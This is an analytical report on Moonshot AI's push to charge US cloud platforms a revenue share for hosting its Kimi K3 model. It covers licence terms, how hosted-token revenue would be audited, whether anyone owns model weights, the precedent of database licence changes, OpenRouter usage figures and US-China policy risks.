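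No company has confirmed any of this. Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment, and Moonshot did not reply. Only one of the three sources said that the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token use were unresolved. The 30 per cent figure has slightly better support, because sources had also told Reuters that Moonshot outlined similar terms to other major customers. But 30 per cent is the most Moonshot was asking for, and nobody has reported what the cloud platforms offered.

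The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* calls the demand aggressive and notes that it reverses the usual arrangement, in which the platform takes a cut and the developer keeps the rest. The reversal makes some sense because a cloud that hosts K3 has to supply all the chips, whereas an app store has few costs for each app it sells.

The talks seem to have made little visible progress by the end of the year. *Moonshot AI*, a company profile that the investment-research firm Sacra updated after 13 November, describes the 30 per cent as a negotiating position, not a rate the cloud platforms had accepted.

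Giacomo Ficari, who runs Moonshot's international business, said in November that the company cooperates with cloud providers such as AWS, Microsoft and Nebius, a specialist AI cloud based in Amsterdam, wallstreet-online reported. This could suggest an agreement to pay, but the article doesn't mention a revenue share, and "cooperation" could mean something else.

Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's business with corporate customers, had described the company's relationship with Amazon in July. According to 智东西's *对话Kimi B端负责人黄震昕* (2026), Moonshot rented servers and networks from AWS around the world, and Amazon offered some older Kimi models on its platforms. Moonshot also sold its API through Amazon's software marketplace, and the two companies developed products together for banks, hospitals and manufacturers. Huang was speaking two weeks before the launch of K3, so the companies could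 have added a revenue share later, but Ficari's remark would be true even without one.

Ficari's examples did not include Google, and less is publicly known about its dealings with Moonshot than about Amazon's or Microsoft's. Google already hosts Zhipu's GLM-5, so it does not object to Chinese models in general.

### What Amazon and Microsoft already sell

In February 2026 Amazon added six open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, to its Bedrock platform (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). By June, Bedrock's documentation listed both K2.5 and K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model (AWS, *Moonshot AI*). These listings aren't evidence that Amazon will pay, because Moonshot didn't require hosts to make an agreement until K3. Huang said in July that Moonshot was pushing to get its newer models onto Bedrock, but Amazon doesn't appear to have added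 K3 or K3.1 Pro.

Amazon customers can rent servers and run K3's weights on them. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, apparently a copy of an AWS post, explains how to do this with two Amazon services that manage large groups of machines. Amazon then earns rent on the servers but sells no tokens. If the customer uses K3 only internally, nobody owes Moonshot anything.

The easier option is to buy from Moonshot through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for other companies' software. On 1 December, Moonshot AI's *Kimi API Platform* listing offered K3.1 Pro, K3 and several older models. Customers could buy $99, $999 or $9,999 of credit, or negotiate a private contract, and the charge appeared on their AWS bill.

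Moonshot is the seller, and the credit pays for tokens on Moonshot's own platform, so the phrase "deployed on AWS" in the listing does not mean that Amazon hosts the models. Moonshot collects the customer's money and pays Amazon for servers. Under a hosting agreement, Amazon would collect the money and pay Moonshot. Huang said Moonshot was rationing tokens among its sales channels because of the chip shortage and was giving the marketplace priority, which suggests that Moonshot badly wants Amazon's business customers, with or without a hosting fee.

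In May, Microsoft's Foundry platform offered Kimi K2.5 and K2 Thinking under Moonshot's name, according to Microsoft's *Moonshot AI* page. Kimi K3 arrived later through Fireworks, which runs the model while Microsoft handles the billing. Presumably Microsoft passes on Fireworks' part of the payment, and Fireworks pays Moonshot whatever their agreement requires. Moonshot's licence requires an agreement once a company earns $20 million a year. Fireworks almost certainly earns more than that, but neither Fireworks nor Moonshot has published an agreement. It is also unclear how much of the customer's payment Microsoft keeps.

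The extra company in the chain could reduce Moonshot's income. Suppose a customer spends $60, Microsoft keeps 10 per cent and Fireworks owes Moonshot 20 per cent of what it receives (both rates are invented). Fireworks receives $54 and pays Moonshot $10.80. If Microsoft hosted K3 itself and paid the same 20 per cent, Moonshot would get $12.

The arrangement lets Microsoft sell K3 without buying chips for it and probably without signing anything with Moonshot. The main weakness is privacy. Microsoft warns that its documentation on where data is processed does not apply to the Fireworks service. A bank that chose Azure for its commitments on data location may be unable to use K3 this way. The bank would be just as wary of Amazon's marketplace, where the seller is a Chinese company.

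Bedrock would suit such a bank much better. According to AWS's post about MiniMax's models, AWS runs Bedrock's models on its own infrastructure and doesn't share customers' content with the developers. A direct agreement with Moonshot would therefore give Amazon and Microsoft something new to sell, but mainly to customers with strict rules about their data.

### Who has signed

The clearest public confirmation of a revenue share is still Chinasoft's announcement in July, which did not disclose the split. Chinasoft's main business is building and running software for other companies, so its agreement is weak evidence about whether a large cloud would pay.

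Reuters' sources did not name the smaller cloud platforms that had signed similar agreements. Moonshot hasn't published a list of its "certified inference partners", whose customers are exempt from the licence's conditions, but a few companies seem likely to be partners.

Together AI is the most likely to have agreed to pay. On 29 July, two days after Moonshot released K3's weights, Together AI (2026) announced a "strategic partnership" that made it a launch platform for K3 and every later open-weight model from Moonshot. The announcement gives no financial terms, but it says that Moonshot had validated the quality of Together's version and that customers who retrain the model may remove the attribution "required in the MIT license". The wording is careless, because K3 isn't under the MIT licence, but the promise fits the exemption for certified partners' customers well.

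Nebius also offered K3 from the day the weights came out. A member of Moonshot's staff spoke in Nebius's webinar about running the model, according to the page for *Kimi K3: From Day-0 Availability to Optimized Inference*. This is evidence of a working relationship, as is Ficari's remark, but it doesn't show that the companies agreed on a particular fee.

Databricks, which provides a platform for companies to store and analyse their data, has published terms for customers who use Kimi models. It describes the models as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot" and as a "first party offering", meaning that Databricks sells them as part of its own service. Customers may not use the models or their output to build a competing product or AI system, and may not remove Moonshot's notices.

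Databricks's terms for Kimi include a ban on building competitors that isn't in Moonshot's public licence for K3. This suggests that Databricks has a private contract with Moonshot, since a host has little reason of its own to protect a Chinese lab from competition. The terms are only indirect evidence of a fee, because they don't specify which Kimi models they cover or whether Databricks pays for them. The ban also means that a business that gets Kimi from a host may have fewer rights than one that downloads the weights.

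These agreements probably give hosts Moonshot's help in running a very large model, as well as permission to offer it. The agreements matter a great deal to a company like Together, which would lose customers if it lacked a popular open model, but going without K3 would hurt Amazon much less.

Moonshot has also been looking for corporate customers without going through the large cloud platforms. On 10 September it launched a programme with IT service companies, whose engineers help Moonshot's install its models at clients' sites, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Expands Enterprise Push Through IT Services Partnerships* (2026).

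### Why the revenue is hard to measure

A 30 per cent share is simple only if both sides agree on the amount it is taken from. Calculating that amount takes several steps, and the host controls the records at each one.

The host's software first counts the tokens each customer sends and the tokens the model generates in reply. As The Next Web pointed out, the host is also the party paying the share. Moonshot can't make its own count because the model runs on the host's computers and the lab receives no usage data from it, so Moonshot has to trust the host's figures or send someone to check them.

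The host then has to convert the token count into a charge, and the price depends on the type of token. DeepInfra, a small inference company, charges $2.85 per million input tokens for K3 and $14.25 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the system has recently processed and kept in memory, costs $0.285 per million tokens. Customers can also pay to keep text in the cache for longer, at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour.

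Caching makes a large difference to programmers' bills because they send the same files to a model repeatedly. Without caching, the software firm that sends 10 million tokens a month and gets 2 million back would pay DeepInfra $57, and a 30 per cent share would be $17.10. If 90 per cent of the input came from the cache, the bill would fall to about $33.90 and the share to about $10.20, excluding any charge for longer storage. The firm uses 12 million tokens in both cases, so an auditor who checked only the total would miss the difference.

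Moonshot would lower its own fee on each customer's work by helping a host to cache more. Huang said that a cache hit rate (the proportion of input that comes from the cache) of 92.5 per cent had cut the effective input price of an earlier model, K2.7 Code, by 74 per cent. Moonshot and AWS were discussing how to share caching techniques, so that customers would get similar performance from either company.

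Discounts complicate the calculation further. Large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud in return for lower prices on everything. If the software firm had a 20 per cent discount, its bill with caching would be about $27.10 and Moonshot's share about $8.10. The cloud would prefer to share only what it receives. Moonshot would then be helping to pay for a discount that the cloud may have given to win an unrelated database contract, so it would prefer a share of the list price.

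Some customers don't pay per token. Together sells reserved capacity, which guarantees a certain throughput. A customer who reserves more than it needs pays for capacity that produces no tokens. The contract has to specify whether Moonshot gets a share of that money.

Revenue is even harder to share when a cloud bundles several models into one product. Suppose a cloud sells an office assistant for $30 a month and uses several models to run it. K3 answers 20 per cent of the requests, but they are long programming jobs that use 60 per cent of the tokens. If the companies divide the revenue by requests, K3 accounts for $6 and Moonshot gets $1.80. If they divide it by tokens, K3 accounts for $18 and Moonshot gets $5.40. Neither method is obviously right, and the cloud can change the result by sending more requests to another model. It is unclear from the phrase "K3-related services" in the Reuters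 report whether Moonshot wanted a share of the revenue from such products.

With the large clouds, disputes over definitions are probably a bigger problem than outright cheating, and an auditor can't resolve them if the contract is vague. The clouds send customers detailed bills, and customers complain if they are overcharged, so a cloud that gave Moonshot lower sales figures would have to keep a second set of records. A listed company with huge revenue would also be risking a scandal to save a fairly small sum.

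Access to data is a separate issue from auditing, since an accountant can compare bills with token totals without reading anyone's prompts. Moonshot might want the prompts because they would help it improve its models. The Next Web considers data access the provision most likely to decide the talks, because business customers will ask what a Chinese company can see. Moonshot would remove much of that objection if it gave up any claim to prompts and accepted audited totals.

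Moonshot could also avoid most of the counting by charging a fixed fee, as MiniMax does for one of its music models. The host would then take the risk that K3 sold badly, and Moonshot would earn nothing extra if it sold well. A minimum payment plus a smaller percentage would split the risk more evenly, but sales would still have to be measured in some way.

### Who needs an agreement more?

Moonshot's best argument is that most customers can't run K3 themselves. The model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, but the server has to hold all of them in memory. Nebius runs each copy on eight Nvidia B300s, among the most powerful AI chips available. Most companies would rather pay a host, and a large host needs Moonshot's permission.

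K3 was also good enough for customers to ask for it by name. In August it ranked first in Arena.ai's test of building web interfaces, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Deutscher (2026), in *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters*, reported that Moonshot's October model, K3.1 Pro, beat GPT-6 Astra on a programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and came slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5. It did much worse on cybersecurity tests because Moonshot had deliberately left cybersecurity material out of its additional training.

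But the size of the model also weakens Moonshot's position, because Moonshot lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. In November Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia after a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which cites The Information. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the money in advance, when 15 per cent is more typical. Exame notes that the company has not publicly confirmed the deal. If the report is right, Moonshot was willing to accept unusually poor terms to get computing power. The clouds have plenty of chips, so Moonshot has more reason to compromise on the percentage.

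The clouds also control the easiest route to large companies, which prefer to buy from a supplier they have already approved. They have other models to sell, too. In February, Amazon added Kimi K2.5 to Bedrock along with models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba. These were older and mostly weaker than K3, but good enough for many tasks. The US clouds also sell leading American models.

Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* gives a more favourable view of Moonshot's position. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI research institute, told the state-run newspaper that the cloud companies' willingness to negotiate proved K3's "irreplaceable value". Their willingness is much weaker evidence than he claims, because a cloud company gives up almost nothing by entering early talks. More than three months have also passed without an announced deal, which suggests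 that the companies could manage without K3 on their own platforms.

Delay probably favors the cloud platforms. Investors recently valued Moonshot at about $50 billion, and a contract with Amazon or Microsoft would help to justify that price, so Moonshot has a reason to settle before its planned Hong Kong listing. However, it must avoid accepting too low a rate, because other hosts would demand the same one if they learned of it. The cloud platforms have no similar deadline, and the US Treasury Secretary's threat to blacklist Moonshot gives them another reason to wait.

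The Next Web argues that if a cloud refuses to host K3, its customers will find the model elsewhere. That argument is weaker now than it was in August, because Microsoft's customers can get K3 from Fireworks without leaving Foundry, and Amazon's can buy it from Moonshot and pay through their usual bill. Both clouds keep their customers, and Amazon is also paid when Moonshot or a customer runs K3 on its servers. A cloud would therefore have to find a 30 per cent share worth paying just to serve the customers these routes don't reach, chiefly those that insist on keeping their data inside Amazon's or Microsoft's own systems.

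## Could hosts and developers avoid the fee?

Hosts that dislike Moonshot's terms can sell another model, and many of their customers wouldn't mind. A small host can lawfully sell Kimi K3 itself without paying, but a large cloud would have to rely on an untested argument that nobody owns the weights.

In its July article on Goldman, The Next Web argued that a fee could drive developers away. Developers chose Chinese models because they were cheap and required no contract. If labs start charging, developers could keep running the last free release or move to a lab that still gives its models away. The lab that charged would then lose the popularity that made the fee worth charging. But Moonshot's fee falls on hosts, so most developers will notice it only if a host raises its price or drops the model.

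### Selling a different model

A host can stay with an older Kimi model because Moonshot's new terms don't apply to weights it released earlier. In June, 22 companies were hosting Kimi K2.6, according to Token Monopoly's price comparison, *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*.

But old models lose customers quickly. Kimi K2.5 was the third most used model on OpenRouter by token count in February 2026. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) shows that none of February's top ten remained on the list by 9 September. Six of September's ten had dropped out by late October. Several of the replacements were newer versions of the same models, which a host would miss by staying on an old release.

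Developers can keep an older model useful by training it further, as Cursor did with Kimi. Fortune reported that after the legal software company Harvey trained K3 further on legal work, the resulting model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Further training works well for one profession or kind of task, but it is unlikely to make K2.6 match K3 across general tasks.

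Switching to a free rival is easier. DeepSeek's V4 models have no hosting conditions, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has none for companies with less than $10 billion in revenue. The investor Tunguz found that the lead among open models on OpenRouter had passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and then to several others. A host that builds its business around one lab's model therefore takes a risk even if the model is free.

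DeepSeek's models may not stay free, however. In about two months, Zhipu went from the MIT licence to requiring a security review for the largest clouds. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 and has hired banks for a possible Shanghai listing, according to Fortune's summary of a report in The Information. DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent, so it gives up far more profit than Zhipu does when a customer buys the same access elsewhere, and future shareholders may question that.

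Many customers could also use a smaller model. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to its own model, built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said companies didn't need ever larger models to get useful results. Small models work best on narrow, repetitive tasks like this, because the owner can train the model on examples and check its answers.

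Switching to a cheaper model can save much more than any hosting fee would add. GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The software firm's monthly code review would cost $2.50 on Flash, compared with $60 on K3, of which $18 would go to Moonshot under a 30 per cent fee. If Flash can review the firm's code well enough, the firm has good reason to switch even without a fee.

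### Running K3 without an agreement

A company can avoid both the fee and the host by running K3 itself for its own staff, which the licence allows for free, but the hardware is an obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) and hasn't published a minimum, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026).

K3 can run on fewer than 64 chips. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running it on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. The weights took up about 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes of memory, which left 38 for the requests in progress. Nebius needs only eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips per copy of the model. Moonshot's figure of 64 is therefore advice on serving many people efficiently.

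Even 16 chips are expensive for a single customer. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they cost about $35,000 a month, and 64 cost about $140,000. The software firm pays Moonshot $60 a month, so it would need nearly 600 times as much work before renting 16 chips became cheaper. Running K3 in-house mainly makes sense for very heavy users and for companies that won't let their data leave their own systems.

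Small hosts can sell K3 without paying, because the requirement starts at $20 million in annual revenue. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, the host Umans AI says it offered the model from the day of its release, using only the public download. It had no advance briefing from Moonshot and doesn't share revenue with it. Umans AI doesn't give its revenue, but it is presumably below the limit.

Companies small enough to be exempt can't replace the large hosts. Selling $1 billion of K3 access a year would take at least 50 of them, each just under the limit. A large host can't split itself into small ones either, because the limit applies to the combined revenue of all its affiliates. A cloud platform could send its customers' requests to an independent start-up that was still below the limit, but one or two big customers would push the start-up over it.

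The remaining option is to ignore the licence, but two incidents in March 2026 suggest that this is difficult to hide, even for a company that doesn't name the model. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that Cursor launched Composer 2 without crediting Kimi K2.5, and that the Japanese company Rakuten removed DeepSeek's licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3. Both incidents became public. A cloud platform couldn't hide that it was offering K3, because customers ask for it by name.

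Business customers would also check the licence. The law firm Cooley tells companies in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that it is often the first legal issue with an open-weight model, before copyright or regulation. A bank's lawyers, for example, would probably ask a cloud whether it had Moonshot's permission.

### Does anybody own the weights?

A software licence works because the developer owns the copyright in the code. Anyone who copies the code without following the licence infringes that copyright, even if they never agreed to its terms. Nobody knows whether copyright also protects a model's weights.

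Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. Copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual weights. US copyright law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output.

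A good counterargument is that courts extend copyright to the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which people can't read either, and that a host copies the weights in full. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler produces those ones and zeros from text a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The small program that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but a host can use different software.

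Many organisations treat weights as if copyright covered them, according to *Licensing Machine Learning models* in The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers. That is a sensible precaution until a court decides whether copyright applies.

#### What a contract can still do

If nobody owns the weights, Moonshot would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but they are much less willing to enforce terms that merely appear on a website.

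Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that asserts essentially the same rights as copyright. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected such a claim by the lyrics site Genius, which didn't own the lyrics but had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. In 2024, a California judge, William Alsup, ruled against the social network X on similar grounds when it tried to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts.

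Most US courts treat a promise to pay as different from a right to forbid copying, so they are likely to enforce it. Henderson and Lemley think courts are less likely to enforce restrictions on competitors.

K3's licence falls somewhere between the two, because it requires an agreement but doesn't set a price. Moonshot could refuse a host at any price, which makes the clause look like a restriction on competitors. A court that enforced the clause would still have to work out how much money Moonshot had lost.

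Moonshot would have a stronger claim against a host that had signed a contract. Alsup distinguished X's standard terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. If Amazon agreed in writing to pay 20 per cent, it would probably owe the money regardless of who owned the weights. Moonshot therefore has another reason to accept a lower rate, because a signed contract is worth more than a licence that a court might not enforce.

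#### Copies from somebody else

Suppose a researcher downloads K3 and accepts Moonshot's licence, then puts a copy on another website, as the licence allows. A large cloud downloads that copy and starts selling access. If copyright covers the weights, the cloud needs permission to use them, so it has to follow the licence. If copyright doesn't cover them, the cloud can argue that it never agreed to the licence. The researcher hasn't broken the licence either, so Moonshot may have nobody to sue.

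Henderson and Lemley point out that open-weight licences are especially vulnerable to this because they are meant to let people pass the model on. People also regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Moonshot requires every copy to include its notice, which makes it harder for a cloud to claim it didn't know about the terms, but knowing about them doesn't by itself mean the cloud agreed to them.

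#### Europe and China

In Europe, copyright in weights is doubtful for much the same reasons, but the EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases. In a 2024 Wolters Kluwer post, *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, the lawyer Nuno Sousa e Silva concluded that this right could cover weights, according to a discussion on The Mail Archive.

This argument has two problems. The right covers collections of independent items, and a single weight means very little without the others. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU or in a country to which the EU has agreed to extend it. A Beijing company such as Moonshot would therefore struggle to claim it even if weights qualified.

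Chinese courts may be more helpful to the labs. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used unfair-competition law to protect the structure and parameters of an AI filter on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, against a rival photo app. That approach avoids the copyright question. But Douyin hadn't offered its model for download, and a court might be less sympathetic to a lab that invited everyone to copy its weights.

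#### Why a large cloud might still sign

By early 2025, no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce terms like these, according to Henderson and Lemley. A large cloud provider could therefore be the first defendant, since it would be easy to find, has plenty of money, and sells a product that an injunction could interrupt. Google and Microsoft might also be reluctant to argue in court that nobody owns model weights, because they develop models too.

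Paying the fee to avoid a legal dispute could be expensive, though. A 30 per cent share of $100 million in annual sales would cost a cloud platform $30 million a year, more than most lawsuits cost. The platform would be more tempted to test the licence in court as its sales of K3 grew.

Moonshot also has reasons to avoid a trial. Labs that train on other people's material make unsympathetic plaintiffs in a copying case. Moonshot already faces accusations that it trained K3 on the outputs of American models, and an American court could order it to hand over documents about that. Both sides would probably rather agree on a percentage than go to trial.

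### What happened when database companies tried this

Software companies have had the same dispute with cloud platforms. Three of them developed popular databases or search engines under open-source licences, and Amazon and others sold hosted versions without paying them. Each company changed its licence to stop this.

| Product | Change of licence | The clouds' response | Reopened? |
|---|---|---|---|
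| MongoDB | October 2018 | Amazon launched a compatible database, DocumentDB | No |
| Elasticsearch | Early 2021 | Amazon developed its own version, OpenSearch | Yes, in 2024 |
| Redis | March 2024 | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a new version, Valkey | Yes, in May 2025 |

MongoDB wrote a new licence, the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the code for the entire service, including the tools that manage and back it up. Large cloud providers don't want to do that, so in practice they have to buy a commercial licence or stop offering the service. Redis and Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, later adopted the same licence alongside their own restrictive ones.

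Amazon didn't pay any of them for the right to keep hosting. DocumentDB accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB, so customers' programs can often use it with few changes. OpenSearch and Valkey are forks, meaning their developers copied the last freely licensed version and continued from there. Amazon also charged at least 20 per cent less for hosted Valkey than for hosted Redis.

Some clouds did make deals. Alibaba Cloud, which now wants to charge other hosts for Qwen3.8-Max, agreed in 2019 to offer MongoDB under licence. Microsoft kept selling hosted Redis under an agreement with the company behind it. These deals show that clouds will sometimes pay for a product their customers want, even when they could build a substitute.

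The changes didn't obviously hurt the companies' sales. MongoDB's revenue rose from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion six years later. Elastic's rose from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to nearly $1.5 billion in the year to April 2025. But both companies were growing just as fast before the new terms could have made much difference. MongoDB's revenue grew by about 60 per cent in both the financial year of its change and the next, and Elastic's grew by about 42 per cent in both. Redis is private and doesn't publish comparable accounts.

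MongoDB gained mainly by keeping other hosts out rather than by charging them. Its own hosted service, Atlas, which runs on machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, came to provide about 70 per cent of its revenue. Moonshot can't easily copy this, because it doesn't have enough chips to serve the customers it would be taking back from other hosts.

Elastic and Redis eventually added an open-source option, the AGPL, which requires a host to publish its changes to the software but not to pay. By then, OpenSearch and Valkey had their own developers and customers, and Amazon kept both projects. If a lab's fee drives hosts away, some may likewise stay away after the lab drops it.

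The free version of a model is harder to improve than the free version of a database. Volunteers and a few teams of paid engineers can add features to a database every month, but a copy of Kimi K2.6 stays about as good as it was until somebody pays to train it further. Training a new model is very expensive. A group of cloud companies could afford it, but the result wouldn't really be a fork.

In other ways, a model fee is easier to avoid. A company that leaves a database has to move its data and test its programs again, which is why the forks stayed so close to the originals. A developer can usually switch models with far less work. The clouds don't have to organise a fork of K3 as long as DeepSeek and others publish free alternatives. Copyright clearly covered the database companies' code, but Moonshot may not own its weights.

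### How much people have used K3 since July

K3 has plenty of hosts on OpenRouter despite Moonshot's terms. Seven companies offered it on 27 July, the day of its release. On 25 November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for the model listed 19. That is only slightly fewer than the 22 that hosted K2.6 in June, although K3 is nearly three times as large and much harder to run.

Prices have also spread out. In August most hosts charged about the same as Moonshot. By late November, only 10 of the 28 offers on OpenRouter matched Moonshot's $3 for input and $15 for output, and output prices ranged from $9.50 to $22.50. (Some companies make several offers, such as a faster version at a higher price.)

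The offer with the largest share of K3's traffic was priced at $0.276 for input, $0.13 for cached input and $9.60 for output. If 90 per cent of the software firm's input came from the cache, it would pay about $20.65 a month there, 42 per cent less than the $35.70 it would pay at Moonshot's prices. The requirement for an agreement evidently hasn't stopped hosts from competing on price.

It is much less clear how many of these hosts pay Moonshot. Nine offers priced input below 50 cents and handled almost 59 per cent of K3's tokens on the site. Some may come from start-ups below the $20 million limit, which owe nothing. Other hosts may have negotiated a low rate or be losing money to win customers. No single offer at Moonshot's standard price had more than 11.4 per cent of the traffic. If Moonshot still had only one offer at that price, other companies handled at least 88.6 per cent.

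An unofficial copy of OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* (2026) page from early November lists 21 hosts, including Alibaba and Amazon Bedrock. Amazon charged the same as Moonshot, and Alibaba charged 15 per cent more. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced that it hosts K3, so this evidence is tentative. If the copy is accurate, Amazon has probably reached some agreement with Moonshot, since Amazon clearly exceeds the revenue limit. The listing doesn't show whether Amazon pays a share of its revenue.

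#### K3 and its free rivals

K3 was outside OpenRouter's ten most used models in the week to 9 September and again in late October, as was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the other large model with a hosting clause. According to OpenRouter, DeepSeek received 26.5 per cent of requests in the week beginning 19 October, Zhipu 10.7 per cent and all of Alibaba's Qwen models together 4.7 per cent. Moonshot wasn't among the nine developers listed by name, so its share was at most 1.8 per cent.

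Growth in the whole market makes this fall from K2.5's third place in February look steeper than it was. Tenth place took 448 billion tokens a week in February and 5.19 trillion in late October, almost twelve times as many. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, handled 819 billion tokens soon after its launch, which would have put it fourth in February but was far below the top ten in October.

The rankings don't suggest that a restrictive licence keeps a model out of the top ten. MiniMax's M3 was ninth in September, although large businesses need the company's permission to use it commercially. The ranked version was free for users, which probably mattered more to them than the terms for hosts. GLM-5.3, with its security review for the largest clouds, was tenth in both months. The most popular models were mostly small, cheap or free. K3 is none of these, and it would have cost more to run under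 any licence.

OpenRouter's figures exclude direct purchases. They also measure tokens and requests rather than revenue, so a cheap model that handles ten times as many tokens as K3 may earn less.

#### American businesses

The share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that pay for a model-serving platform rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent by June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). By August it was 6.4 per cent, or 3.6 per cent of all the businesses Ramp tracks, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

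The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month both before and after Moonshot published K3's licence. If the licence deterred businesses from using open models in general, the effect was too small to see by August. But Ramp's measure is a poor test of the licence's effect because it doesn't separate K3 from DeepSeek or other models. The platforms also sell closed models, so the share of businesses using open ones is probably lower than the measure suggests.

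American labs were cutting their prices at the same time. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September, a drop of 41 per cent. Cheaper American models could reduce demand for Chinese ones even if no lab charged hosts a fee. When a host pays Moonshot out of its own margin, its customers' bills stay the same, so the fee wouldn't appear in Ramp's spending data.

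## How could Washington and Beijing affect the fee?

An American cloud platform can host GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without signing a contract with Zhipu or paying it. To host Kimi K3, the platform has to sign a contract with Moonshot, a Beijing company, and keep paying it, so either government can block the deal or attach conditions. Neither appeared to have blocked one by early December 2026, but US officials had threatened Moonshot with sanctions, and China had started requiring companies to register some technology licences before foreigners could use them.

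Governments have much less power over a free download than over a fee. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. By July 2026, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries. Such a ban would affect free and paid models alike, whereas sanctions on one lab would mostly make it harder for that lab to collect money.

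The risk is much smaller when the host is Chinese. If Alibaba paid Moonshot for the right to run K3 for customers in mainland China, the model and the money would stay in the country. But Goldman expected businesses abroad to pay more than customers in China, and many of those businesses buy from American clouds.

### What US officials accused Moonshot of

On 22 July, five days after K3's launch, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of developing K3 with the help of a model it had "distilled", Anthropic's Fable. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He alleged that the company had built an internal system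 to distill American models on a large scale in a way that was hard to detect, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

Moonshot did not immediately respond. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the claims "entirely unfounded". Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

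In February, Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service. This makes Kratsios's claim more believable but doesn't prove it, because those interactions took place months before K3's launch and Anthropic competes with all three labs.

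The chip accusation matters little to a cloud that would run K3 on its own hardware. The distillation accusation is more awkward because it concerns the model itself. If it is true, a cloud hosting K3 would be paying Moonshot for a model built partly on Anthropic's work, and Amazon and Google are both major investors in Anthropic.

The Next Web reported that three US agencies widened the accusation in September, issuing an advisory that accused six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. An accusation doesn't make a contract illegal, but a cloud platform's lawyers would have to consider it. Replacing K3 with a free DeepSeek model wouldn't remove the political risk, because DeepSeek is also among the accused companies.

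### Sanctions and the Entity List

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the accusations by writing that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose covert distillation amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). AsiaOne reported that he was considering both for Moonshot. The two measures would affect a hosting fee very differently.

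Suppliers generally need a licence from the US Commerce Department to provide American goods, software or technology to a company on its Entity List, and the department often refuses. A listed lab would therefore struggle to buy Nvidia's best chips. But the list restricts what a company can receive, so an American cloud platform could still pay a listed lab for permission to host its model.

Zhipu's experience supports this. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, yet Google and Amazon both offered its models in 2026. Those models were free to host, so their availability doesn't show that a large cloud would sign a paid contract with a listed lab. A contract could also require the cloud to share technology, as in Moonshot's discussions with AWS about how to share caching techniques. AWS might need a licence to give its own unpublished methods to a listed company.

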